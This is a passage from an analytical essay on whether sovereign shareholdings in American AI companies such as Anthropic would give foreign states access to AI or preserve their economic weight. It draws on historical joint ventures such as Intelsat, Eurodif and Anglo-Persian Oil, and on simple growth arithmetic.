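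The government relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's account, reports that a California court ruled for the company in August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished it for speaking publicly about AI policy. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The court accepted that Anthropic might mean well, but said the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Because the company trains Claude to refuse some tasks, the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would also limit military uses.

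That reasoning could apply to almost any developer, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government urged it to refuse on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling doesn't cover the rest of the federal government.

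The state took nothing directly from Anthropic's shareholders. Nobody blocked them from voting or selling their shares, and the company's managers still decided which military uses to allow. MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says* reports Anthropic's claim that the retaliation could cost it billions of dollars. But The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports that the company's value rose from $965 billion in a private financing in May to $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market. About $107 billion of the increase came from the share sales, so earlier holders gained at most about 24% in six months.

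A separate order in June was more worrying for foreigners. According to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny two of its models to every foreign national, and the company switched them off for everyone. Weiss sells investment advice, so it is a weak source for the details. Fortune (2026) quoted the analyst David Linthicum, who expected Anthropic and the government to reconcile within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later. Fortune also suggested that foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries. A Korean fund that owned Anthropic shares would have kept them, but Korean companies lost access to the models.

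### Losing the vote and losing the money

| Case | Could the owner vote? | Could it collect the profit? | Could it sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wingtech in Nexperia | No | No | No |
| Nippon Steel in US Steel | Yes, except on vetoed decisions | Yes | Yes, subject to review |
| "Unfriendly" holders of Russian shares | Often not | Only into a restricted account | Rarely, and at a large discount |
| Anthropic's shareholders | Yes, but the founders have a majority | Yes, if the company paid any | Yes, after any agreed waiting period |

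Foreign owners lost control more often than they lost access to their money. Of the four groups of owners, three lost some or all of their control, two of these also lost access to their money, and the fourth kept both. The owners who lost both came from countries in serious conflict with the host state, while the Japanese owner lost only part of its control. BAE's American business fits the same pattern.

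These four cases are better evidence of what a host state can do than of how often it does it, since they are few and all attracted attention because something went wrong. Foreigners own nearly a fifth of the shares listed in the United States, and most collect their dividends without difficulty.

Small shareholders may not mind losing their votes. A fund with 1% of Anthropic would lose almost nothing if a rule removed its vote, because the vote never affected anything. A government that invested to secure access to the models or to prevent a dangerous sale would have invested for the vote or the contract. Losing control, the more common kind of loss, would therefore hurt it more. Control can also protect the money, as Wingtech found when it could no longer see Nexperia's accounts.

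### How well the safeguards worked

Bostrom responds that widely held shares, assets abroad and the wish to attract investors would discourage a government from using its powers. All three have protected many firms, and the cases give each some support.

Having influential owners did little to protect foreign shareholders when the state could treat foreigners separately. Norway's fund and the large American asset managers were powerful investors but had little influence in Moscow, and Russian shareholders in the same companies had little to lose when the government froze the foreigners' shares. Nippon Steel fared better in its purchase of US Steel, partly because influential Americans stood to gain. US Steel's American shareholders had voted overwhelmingly to sell at $55 a share, and they would be paid only if the government let the purchase go ahead.

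Amazon and Google had large stakes in Anthropic. MeriTalk reports that 17 former senior security officials, including a former director of national intelligence, also supported the company by asking the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, which they warned would let any administration punish companies it disliked. Neither the investors' stakes nor the officials' support stopped the designation. They may have helped keep it narrow, though the wording of the law could explain that just as well.

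Assets abroad helped Wingtech, Nexperia's Chinese owner, more. Nexperia's Chinese units stopped following instructions from Nijmegen in October 2025, and they rebuilt their information systems after the Dutch side blocked their staff accounts the following March, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*. The units could keep making chips, and Beijing could stop the exports that carmakers needed. That was probably why the Dutch government suspended its order so quickly, though Wingtech did not get its shares back.

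Foreign shareholders did better with the Russian internet company Yandex. Its parent was a Dutch company listed in New York, with a small part of its business outside Russia, including a data centre in Finland. In 2024 the parent sold the Russian business for about $5 billion, at a large discount required by the Russian government. The foreign shareholders kept the rest, which became Nebius, a supplier of computing power for AI. By late 2025 Nebius was worth more than $20 billion. Shareholders could not have counted on that rise, but they would have missed it if those assets had been in Russia.

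A Dutch or Swiss parent company does not by itself protect foreign owners. In 1942 the United States seized General Aniline & Film, a chemical company that Germany's IG Farben had held through a Swiss company. The Swiss company said it had cut its ties with the Germans, and spent about twenty years in court before it received part of the proceeds from the sale. The Finnish data centre and its staff protected Yandex's shareholders because they were out of Moscow's reach. The copies of models that Bostrom suggests keeping abroad would similarly be out of Washington's reach. They could be used immediately, without factories or parts, but would fall behind within months if the researchers stayed in the United States.

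Congress dropped a proposed tax on foreigners' dividends in 2025, apparently because it wanted to attract investors. The United States needed their money, and they could sell their holdings before the measure became law. Russia had already lost most Western investment through the war and sanctions, so it had little more to lose by freezing foreigners' shares.

Anthropic's listing weakens this safeguard, because investors did not seem frightened by the political risk. The company's prospectus warned of "political backlash" and "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). A court had upheld the Pentagon's designation two months earlier. Demand was still so strong that around half of the institutions that applied for shares received none, according to The Irish Times. That response would do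 little to discourage an official who wanted to restrict an AI company further.

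## What partners in jointly owned strategic ventures received

Most people who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 probably wanted a return on their money. Governments have sometimes joined strategic ventures to use what the venture made instead, such as satellite links, an atomic bomb, reactor fuel or oil for warships. Their experience is some of the best evidence on whether a stake in an AI company would give a country access to the AI.

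### Intelsat

Intelsat, which MacAskill took as the model for his proposed AGI project, began as an American move in the Cold War. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into space, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a worldwide satellite system with other countries. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, which MacAskill wrote with Rose Hadshar, COMSAT raised $200 million in its first share sale and had ordered a satellite before any other government signed. The United States could have built the system without partners, but it needed other countries to reserve radio frequencies and allow ground stations on their land, and it wanted the credit for connecting developing countries.

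Under the interim agreements of 1964, votes depended on each member's expected international telephone traffic, including long domestic calls such as those to Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and a limit on new members' votes kept its share from falling below 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of major decision, it also needed the support of other members with 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed at least one European country. If members had not agreed on a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, however, 8.5% was enough, and the United States could proceed with the support of those three countries alone. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

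The return on capital worked differently from an ordinary dividend. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), which replaced the interim terms, each member's share of the investment matched its share of the use, apart from a minimum for very small users. Suppose that the satellites cost $50 million a year to run, and that members wanted $20 million a year as a return on their capital. Intelsat would charge its users $70 million. A member with 3% of the use would pay $2.1 million and receive $0.6 million of the return, for a net cost of

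0.03 × 70 − 0.03 × 20 = $1.5 million,

which is exactly 3% of the running costs. The return was therefore mostly a rebate on the member's own bills. A country that invests in AI shares as insurance wants the opposite, a claim on profits from other people's use.

A stake did not buy cheaper service either. Intelsat had to charge every user the same rate for the same kind of service and offer that service to all areas of the world. Unlike ordinary customers, members had votes, could compete for contracts, and received all of Intelsat's inventions and technical data free of charge. European governments wanted the technical data and the votes most. They had considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they did not have the technology.

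In return for a quick deal on American terms, the United States had promised to renegotiate later, when everyone expected its lead to have shrunk. The new terms took effect in 1973 and were much better for the other members. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system, so the United States could no longer pass ordinary decisions alone. COMSAT had to hand over management of Intelsat by 1979, and members gained a procedure for setting up separate regional systems. By the 1980s European and Arab systems were competing with Intelsat. Free access to Intelsat's technology may have helped some members build them, though it is hard to say how much.

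Intelsat's partners shared the commercial part of the technology. The treaty barred Intelsat from providing specialised services for military purposes, and the armed forces built their own classified satellites. American arms export controls made it hard for Intelsat even to get technical information about those satellites. Intelsat later lost much of its telephone business to fibre-optic cables, and the end of the Cold War removed the original American motive for the venture. Its members privatised it in 2001.

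### Britain and the atomic bomb

The British claim on the atomic bomb was an agreement between governments, so Britain held no shares and could expect no dividend. Its scientists had done much of the early work. In September 1941 Britain became the first state to decide to build a bomb, according to Brown in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but the British thought they were ahead and showed little interest. A year later the American project was far bigger, and Britain could not spare the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant. The minister in charge warned that Britain's research was "a dwindling asset".

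Britain therefore had little bargaining power when it negotiated the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) with the United States. It did well on military questions. Neither country would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. The two would share research fully, but would share information about large plants only through special arrangements. Britain agreed to receive commercial benefits on whatever terms the American president thought fair after the war. In the terms used for AI shares, the United States could choose h, Britain's share of the profit, afterwards.

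In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill initialled the Hyde Park aide-mémoire, which provided that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries agreed to end it. But Roosevelt never told his government about it. After his death American officials had no authenticated copy, and the secretary of war had to ask the British for one. A trusted officer flew a photograph of it out to him, as Churchill explained in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

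President Truman signed another promise of "full and effective cooperation" in November 1945. When the British asked for help with a plutonium reactor, he replied that the promise covered only basic science, according to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 then made sharing restricted nuclear information a crime punishable by death. Brown writes that officials still had to tell the responsible congressional committee about the Quebec Agreement in 1947, so Congress had cut off Britain without knowing everything the United States had promised.

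Britain had uranium ore that the Americans needed. Under a temporary arrangement, each country received half of the new ore, much of it from the Belgian Congo, and British stocks piled up while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 Britain gave up most of the ore, and the Quebec Agreement with its right of consent, in return for exchanges in nine technical areas. Arneson notes that the Americans then kept those exchanges narrower than the British wanted. Middle powers that hope to trade chips for access to AI face the same danger, because the other side can interpret its promise after it has received the chips.

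The British government had already decided in secret, in January 1947, to build its own bomb. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin told his colleagues, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." Britain tested a bomb in October 1952 and went on to develop a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957 made the United States feel vulnerable. The next year, Congress amended the law to let the United States share weapons data, but only with nations that had made substantial progress of their own, as Lowry (2018) recounts. The agreement that followed depended on this condition, and the preamble to a later version, the US and UK governments' *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (2014), still cited both countries' "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons".

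Even then the access came in stages. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told Parliament in 1958 that American law still ruled out the transfer of complete weapons, according to Hansard's *United Kingdom and USA Atomic Energy*. A year later the two governments let Britain buy weapon parts other than warheads and allowed each country to send the other nuclear material (Hansard's *Atomic Energy Anglo American Agreement*). From 1958 the United States also sent Britain detailed drawings of modern hydrogen bombs so that it could manufacture them. According to London Review of Books' *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, Britain had wanted its own hydrogen bomb to influence American nuclear policy, but the United States ended up with substantial power over British nuclear policy instead.

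Britain's own bomb seems to have done more to secure an agreement with the United States than its early contribution or the three written promises it had received. Sputnik was launched at almost the same time, so the two causes are hard to separate. France tested a bomb in 1960 and got no comparable agreement, which suggests that a country needed both its own weapon and American trust.

### Iran and Eurodif

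Eurodif was a company based in France that enriched uranium for nuclear power stations. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that readily splits, from about 0.7% in natural uranium to a few per cent for most reactors. Uranium enriched much further can be used in a bomb. France set up Eurodif in 1973 with several European partners, and Iran joined after Sweden left.

Iran held an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif. Its atomic energy organisation owned 40% of a company named Sofidif, which owned 25% of Eurodif. A French state body owned the other 60% of Sofidif, so it could presumably decide how Sofidif voted. According to the French Court of Cassation's *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989), Iran would be entitled to 10% of the enriched uranium, and it lent $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission, with a guarantee from the French state.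 In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. It also took 20% of a company that planned a second plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*.

After the revolution of 1979, Iran's new government abandoned the nuclear programme, stopped buying enriched uranium and stopped paying what it owed. Eurodif and Sofidif sought compensation, and French courts let them freeze up to 9 billion francs that France owed Iran on the loan, as security for their claims. Iran argued that the money was immune because it belonged to a foreign state, but the court disagreed because Iran had lent it for the same commercial project.

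France repaid Iran $330 million in a partial settlement in 1986, and the two governments sent the rest of the dispute to arbitration (MEES's *Financial and Banking News* (1987)). French officials hoped that Iran would then help free French hostages in Lebanon, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan*. So Iran's leverage in Lebanon probably helped it recover money that its contract had not secured.

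The two sides settled at the end of 1991, and Iran received a total of $1.6 billion in principal and interest. If that total includes the $330 million, Iran earned about 3% a year over nearly 17 years. American prices rose roughly 2.6-fold in that time, so Iran got back about $0.6 billion in 1975 dollars for the $1 billion it had lent.

Iran never received any uranium. By 1991 it wanted some again, and talks with France broke down that July when it asked for enriched uranium as part of the deal (Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*). France refused, maintaining that the old contract had expired in 1990. Iran kept its 10% stake, but the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) later explained that the 1991 agreements gave it no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium.

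The stake still earned money for a while. A questioner at the ministry's briefing put Iran's dividends for 2006 at €17 to €18 million. Then the UN Security Council ordered sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme, and in February 2007 France began blocking the payments. The plant stopped production in 2012, according to France's nuclear safety regulator, ASNR. Orano, the French state-controlled nuclear company, still listed Sofidif as a 60%-owned subsidiary in its *Annual Activity Report 2025*.

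Eurodif is weaker evidence than Iranian officials claim when they cite it as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable and that Iran needs its own enrichment plants. Iran broke the contract first, and in 1991 it had no working power station to fuel. Eurodif supplied its other partners without trouble, but it also supplied almost 100 reactors around the world, many of which belonged to customers with no shares. Iran could not get the fuel despite its stake, although friendly countries could get it without one.

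A second European enrichment company, Urenco, gave its partners more equal access. The British government, the Dutch government and two German utilities together each own a third, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* (2026). Urenco operates under a treaty between the three countries and has plants in all of them. At Eurodif, only France had the technology, so the other partners could not properly judge decisions such as whether to invest in a new process. A Dutch minister with doubts about Urenco could at least ask engineers working in the Netherlands.

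### Britain and the Anglo-Persian Oil Company

Before the First World War the British navy was switching from coal to oil, although Britain had abundant coal and little oil. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company had found oil in south-western Persia, now Iran, but had trouble raising the capital to expand. In May 1914 the government agreed to buy £2,000,000 of ordinary shares, £1,000 of preference shares and £199,000 of debentures, which are a form of loan (The Spectator (1914)). The purchase gave it control, with 51% of the shares according to Iran Chamber Society's *History of Iran* and 53% according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company*. Two government directors could veto any board decision.

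The navy got its oil through a separate thirty-year contract, and the government kept the price secret. The Times welcomed the arrangement because it would also help the navy bargain with other oil companies, according to *Oil for British Navy*, a New Zealand newspaper report on Papers Past. Britain bought new shares when the company needed cash and negotiated access at the same time, which is close to what Davidson recommends for AI.

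A controlling shareholder that is also a customer can take its return in cheap supplies. Suppose that the navy bought 500,000 tons a year at £1 below the market price. The government would save £500,000 on fuel, but the company's profit would fall by the same amount, and 51% of that loss would be the government's. Its net gain would be

£500,000 − 0.51 × £500,000 = £245,000,

which the other shareholders would pay for. Because the price was secret, they could not easily tell whether this was happening. Foreign shareholders in an AI company would face the same problem if the host state controlled it and also bought its models.

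Britain made a great deal of money from the company, which grew into BP. The government collected dividends and taxes for decades. It sold its last shares in 1987, when they were worth billions of pounds, though it had bought more shares over the years.

Persia's agreement with the company was much more like an outside shareholder's. It received 16% of the net profits, had no say in running the company, and complained for years about how the company calculated the figure. In 1932 it cancelled the concession. Papers Past's *Persia and Oil* reports that Britain protested as the protector of its citizens' property, as a shareholder and as a fuel customer. The two sides agreed on a new concession the next year, which lasted until Iran nationalised the oil industry in 1951. By then the British Treasury was collecting more from the company in taxes than Iran received in royalties.

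The British directors' veto had no power over the Iranian parliament. The company's British staff left, and Britain organised a boycott that stopped most of Iran's oil exports. In August 1953 the British and American intelligence services helped overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. Under a settlement the next year, the company received 40% of a new consortium that would produce and sell the oil, while Iran kept formal ownership. The navy did not run out of fuel, partly because the company also had fields in Kuwait and Iraq.

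### Site, contract and the ability to build

| Partner | Who controlled the site | Contract or promise | Could it build its own? | What it gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other members of Intelsat | United States launched the satellites; members owned their ground stations | Service at equal rates, free technical data | Not in 1964; some could by the 1980s | Both, but no military systems |
| Britain in the atomic project | United States | Three written promises | Yes, from 1952 | Little after the war until 1958, then weapon designs |
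| Iran in Eurodif | France | 10% of the uranium | No | No uranium, most of the loan's value, some dividends |
| Britain in Anglo-Persian | The company, on Persian territory | Fuel for thirty years | No oil at home, but fields elsewhere | The fuel and a large profit, until it lost the wells |

In each dispute, whoever controlled the site had the stronger position. France could refuse to ship uranium, and Iran could take over the wells although Britain owned most of the company. More recently, the French company Orano was on the weaker side. It sought arbitration after losing operational control of its uranium mine in Niger, along with its right to buy the output. In September 2025 a tribunal ruled in its favour on the uranium stored there, but Orano complained that a shipment left the site anyway. These are the company's own accounts, but nobody seems to dispute that Niger's government now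 runs the mine.

Contracts worked well while the two sides were on good terms. The British navy bought Persian oil for decades, and Intelsat's members got their telephone links. The contracts were least useful in a crisis, when a government that had bought access as insurance would need them most. Washington's promises to Britain failed even without a quarrel, because a new president read them narrowly and Congress passed a law that overrode them.

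In two cases, partners got better terms because they could build their own version. The Europeans got better rules at Intelsat once the United States expected its lead to shrink, and Britain got American weapon designs once it no longer badly needed them. This supports Leicht's argument for an independent frontier model over Davidson's advice to rely on access. However, Britain spent more than a decade and a great deal of scarce money developing that ability, and few other countries could have done it.

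Shares by themselves added little access. At Intelsat they brought technical data and votes, and at Anglo-Persian they brought a veto. A fund with a small stake in Anthropic is roughly in Iran's position at Eurodif after 1991, with a right to dividends but no right to the product. The difference is that the fund's country can still buy Claude as long as the US government allows it.

### How far satellites, uranium and oil resemble AI

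Satellite communication was mainly a commercial technology, and it worked better as more countries joined, since a call needs someone at the other end. AI companies also want foreign customers, but their models work without them. AI's military uses are also more important and harder to separate from its commercial ones. An army could build its own satellites and leave the telephone system to Intelsat, whereas a model that finds software flaws for a bank can also find them for an attacker. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that this would make the United States less willing to share, and suggest limiting membership to the Five Eyes, the English-speaking countries that already share intelligence. That would leave out the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which have the most to offer in chipmaking.

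The Netherlands and Taiwan give the allies a better position than they had in 1964. The United States could launch satellites without European technology then, but it cannot yet make the best AI chips without Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories.

Enriched uranium resembles AI more closely, because the same technology has civilian and military uses and the host state has good reason to guard it. But a country can store reactor fuel. A power station typically refuels every year or two, so a government with two years' supply could wait out a long dispute. A country that rents a model over the internet can lose access the same day, as Korean companies did when Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026. A copy on the country's own computers would be more like stored fuel, though it would lose value as newer models appeared.

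Atomic weapons also became outdated. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb a month after Britain's first atomic test, which made the British design relatively obsolete, according to the UK Defence Journal. But an old bomb can still destroy a city, so Britain had a deterrent even while it was behind. It is less clear that an old AI system would protect a country against a newer one. An outdated cyber defence might fail almost completely, and partly catching up would then be worth much less than it was to Britain.

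Oil is the least similar of the three. Many countries sell it, and one supplier's oil can replace another's, which is why Britain could manage without Iran's. Only a few companies make frontier AI models, and most of them are under the same government's jurisdiction. Britain was also far stronger than Persia, and in November 1914 it landed troops at the head of the Persian Gulf, partly to protect the company's refinery and pipeline. A middle power that owned half of an American AI company would be weaker than the United States and could not use troops to protect the company's data centres there.

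## Whether money would make up for lost power

Suppose that an AI company makes large profits, its charter gives foreign shareholders their full share, and the host state lets them collect their dividends every year. A government that bought the shares as insurance against transformative AI still has to consider what the money can do for it if another state has meanwhile become far stronger.

### Absolute wealth and relative position

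A country's absolute wealth is how much it has, and its relative position is how its wealth or power compares with other countries'. Most public services depend on absolute wealth. A hospital that can cure a disease cures it just as well if the country next door has better hospitals. But for defence, relative position matters. An air force that grows from 100 aircraft to 150 gives less protection than before if the only likely attacker has gone from 100 to 1,000.

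The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that states often refuse deals that would make everyone richer because each worries that a partner that gains more will later use the difference against it. How much this matters depends on the partner. South Korea has more to fear from North Korea's army than from America's, and dividends from American AI could pay for better air defences against the North. But South Korea would still have less bargaining power with Washington over trade, military bases and the terms of their alliance.

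Security depends only partly on how powerful a country is relative to others. A country with nuclear weapons can deter a much richer one if a few of its missiles would get through. But this protection may weaken if the richer country's technology advances much faster, because better defences could stop those missiles.

### The stake a country would need

The following example is invented. Let W be the world's output in one year. A country produces 3% of it, roughly as Britain does, and owns 1% of an AI company. World output then grows tenfold, and all the growth (9W) takes place in the leading state. The company earns 20% of that growth as profit and pays it all out. The country's income becomes

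0.03W + 1% × 20% × 9W = 0.03W + 0.018W = 0.048W,

which is 60% more than before. But 0.048W out of 10W is about 0.5% of world output, down from 3%. If the leading state started with a quarter of world output, its output would go from about 8 times the country's income to about 190 times.

The shares would be an excellent investment. One per cent of the six leading American technology companies costs about $160 billion at Hill and Menke's valuation. World output is about $120 trillion, so the dividend would be about $2.2 trillion a year. Buyers evidently don't expect a boom like this, or the shares would cost far more. Even with the dividend, the country's weight in the world economy would fall to about a sixth of what it was.

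To keep its 3%, the country would need an income of 0.3W, so the dividends would have to supply 0.27W. The company pays out 1.8W, and 0.27/1.8 = 15%. In general,

stake needed = country's share of world output / company's share of the growth.

The size of the growth cancels out of this formula, because a bigger boom raises the dividends and the income needed to keep up in the same proportion. But the stake needed to double the country's income gets smaller as the boom gets bigger.

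| Company's share of the growth | Stake needed to keep 3% of world output | Stake needed to double income if world output grows tenfold | Stake needed to double income if it grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 6.7% | 0.61% |
| 12.5% | 24% | 2.7% | 0.24% |
| 20% | 15% | 1.7% | 0.15% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.7% | 0.06% |

If the company kept only 2.2% of the growth, Nordhaus's average for past innovations, the country could own the whole company and still fall behind.

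At current prices, 15% of the six companies would cost about $2.4 trillion, more than the total assets of Norway's state fund. A 15% stake is also many times what sovereign funds seem to own now, and none appears to have reached 5% of Anthropic. The country must still own 15% after any dilution, or 20% if the host state kept a quarter of each dividend. Bostrom suggests 20% as the ceiling for any one country.

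Small countries with large funds are in a much better position. Norway produces about 0.4% of world output, so it would need only 2% of the companies, or about $320 billion. Its fund already owns roughly 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Kuwait would need about 0.7%, or $110 billion. Its fund held $803 billion in October 2023, according to WordDisk's *Kuwait Investment Authority*, which appears to be a copy of an encyclopedia article. Britain, Japan and South Korea have much bigger economies to match and much smaller state savings relative to their size.

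The countries outside the leading state could not all keep their positions by owning shares in the company. They produce about three-quarters of world output, so if the company earned 20% of the growth, they would together need 0.75/0.2 = 375% of its shares.

### Whether one state would get all the growth

The example puts all the growth in one state, which is a pessimistic assumption for everyone else. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Davidson, examines how something close to it could happen without any aggression. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative sizes. But once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can invest its output in more of them, and larger economies may then grow faster than smaller ones. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

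Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose that one country starts at 8 and another at 1, and k is 0.01. After ten years, the first has 8/0.2 = 40 and the second has 1/0.9 = 1.1, so a lead of 8 to 1 has become 36 to 1. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. A state with a quarter of world output couldn't outgrow a bloc of all the others, so Davidson thinks it would first need more than half. He thinks the United States could plausibly do this and might reach about 70% if AI did for it what the industrial revolution did for Britain.

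He is more worried by the objection that other countries could copy the leader's inventions. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make money by helping foreign firms build better robots, and those robots would be in Germany or South Korea. He concludes that the leader would probably need a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that secrets would leak much less once AI systems did the research, because no humans would know them. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow the rest, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

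If the technology does spread, growth at home would probably matter more to a middle power than its shares. If the country in the example tripled its own income after paying for the AI it uses, it would gain 0.06W, more than three times the dividend. It would then have 1.1% of world output, and the stake it needs to keep its 3% share would fall from 15% to about 12%.

A lead might also become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Davidson points out that a state with 90% of world output when people begin to exploit the resources of the rest of the solar system might claim 90% of those too. Other states could then never catch up, even after the leader ran out of new technology to discover.

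### What foreign-owned AI does to incomes at home

A country that uses foreign AI also has to pay for it, and these payments work against its dividends. A model by Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, shows how. Leaving out taxes and transfers, the income of a country's residents is

wages + (1 − a) × income from machines + (1 − b) × income from AI,

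where a and b are the fractions of the machines and the AI that foreigners own. Suppose that a country's output rises from 100, all of which went to residents, to 150. Wages are 65, the machines earn 60 and the AI earns 25. If foreigners own 30% of the machines and all of the AI, residents receive 65 + 42 + 0 = 107. Output has risen by 50%, and their income by 7%.

In this model foreign ownership also narrows inequality within the country, because much of the income that leaves would have gone to the richest residents. That isn't much of a benefit, since nobody at home gains from it. The model leaves out income from assets abroad, which AI shares would provide. A country that provides 3% of an AI company's profit would get the same amount back by owning 3% of the company. Owning 3% of the six American companies would cost about $480 billion, a fifth of the cost of owning 15%.

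Growiec and his colleagues also expect the gains to move from AI software to the hardware it runs on. Software is easy to copy, so once AI can do all the essential work, chips and robots become scarce and their owners eventually receive nearly all the income. Software's share of income might rise sharply before it shrinks. A fund that held only AI developers could therefore do very well for some years before the makers of chips and robots began earning most of the money.

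*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country such as the UK that pays foreign owners for its AI. In the simulation, these payments are about an eighth of output, and foreigners gradually come to own about 70% of the country's capital stock. If the payments rise to a quarter or half of output, foreigners end up owning almost all of it. Wossnig stresses that these results are not forecasts and depend on the model's assumptions, including an economy that always runs at full capacity. But they suggest that the 0.03W the country in the invented example earned at home might not stay with its residents.

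Taxes can recover some of the money more directly than shares. Wossnig finds that taxes on company profits, robots or computing capture little of the payments for AI, while a levy on AI revenue earned in the country, or a tax on the money as it leaves, does capture them. If a $3.6 trillion economy paid an eighth of its output abroad for AI, a 10% levy on that $450 billion would raise $45 billion a year. At a return of 8%, the country would need about $560 billion of shares to earn as much. But the AI company might raise its prices in response, and the United States might retaliate.

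A levy would also help the budget. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) finds that when the income from new machines goes abroad, residents' income grows only through wages, so the government loses revenue from taxes on both capital and consumption. If the government taxes the machines where they are used, foreign owners pay too, and the strain on the budget is slightly smaller than in the paper's baseline.

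### Whether a tiny stake would be enough

A country might not mind falling behind if it became rich enough, as in Bostrom's comparison of ten solar systems with a thousand galaxies. He adds that people might get even the ten without investing. If one slightly generous person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, that would be one galaxy. A galaxy like ours has roughly 100 billion stars, enough to give each of the 8 billion people alive about ten solar systems. Charities that own part of the AI companies could make similar gifts, as could governments that spent a fraction of one per cent of their output on foreign aid.

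The table supports a modest version of this argument that doesn't depend on galaxies. If world output grows a hundredfold and the company earns 20% of the growth, a 0.15% stake in the company doubles the income of a country that starts with 3% of world output.

Bostrom gives several reasons for caution. The astronomical gains might never come, for instance because someone else has a claim to the resources of space. Rich people, charities and states may behave differently after such a huge change. Many also care about rank, which no amount of wealth can give to everyone. The prospect of these gains may also not seem realistic enough beforehand to comfort a government that sees a rival pulling ahead, and that government might take desperate measures. He thinks seeing its shares already rising in value would reassure it more.

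That last point is a better argument for owning shares than the galaxies are. If a stranger's generosity is enough, a finance minister has no reason to buy shares. Shares at least give a legal right to the money. But neither the gift nor the shares would protect the country if a much stronger state wanted what it had. The argument that a tiny stake is enough doesn't account for security.

In Forethought's newsletter, Davidson describes middle powers in much this position. Their citizens "could be very rich absolutely" while their countries lost most of their economic weight. He proposes that the superintelligence refuse to help crush them, which would keep them safe however far they fell behind. He suggests it might also make sure they kept equal access to frontier systems, which could prevent them from falling behind at all. He wants them to start pressing for this now, since they will have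 less leverage as the United States pulls further ahead.

Without such a safeguard, large dividends could make a country easier to coerce. In the invented example, the country receives 0.018W of its 0.048W income, or 38%, from one foreign company. If it owned the 15% of the company needed to keep its rank, dividends would provide 0.27W of its 0.3W income, or 90%. The leading state could then threaten to stop those dividends unless the country gave up a military base or changed its laws.

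### Kuwait's investments in 1990 and 1991

Kuwait shows how foreign investments can help a state in an emergency. It began investing its surplus oil revenue through a London office in 1953, and from 1976 it put at least 10% of state revenue into a fund for future generations, according to Kuwait Investment Authority's *About KIA*. Country Studies' *Persian Gulf States* reports that in 1987 Kuwait earned $6.3 billion from foreign investments and $5.4 billion from oil. By early 1990 the investments were worth more than $100 billion.

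Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and controlled the country within two days. On the day of the invasion, Bush (1990), in *Executive Order 12723*, froze the American property of Kuwait's government "or any entity purporting to be" that government, so that Iraq could not claim the money through a puppet regime. He later reported that Kuwait had asked for the freeze (govinfo, 1991). Britain and then the United States allowed the Kuwait Investment Office in London to keep operating (Los Angeles Times, 1990). The office became the finance ministry of the government in exile and sent it money in Saudi Arabia. With no oil income, the government and the Kuwaitis in exile lived on investment returns and the proceeds from selling some of the investments.

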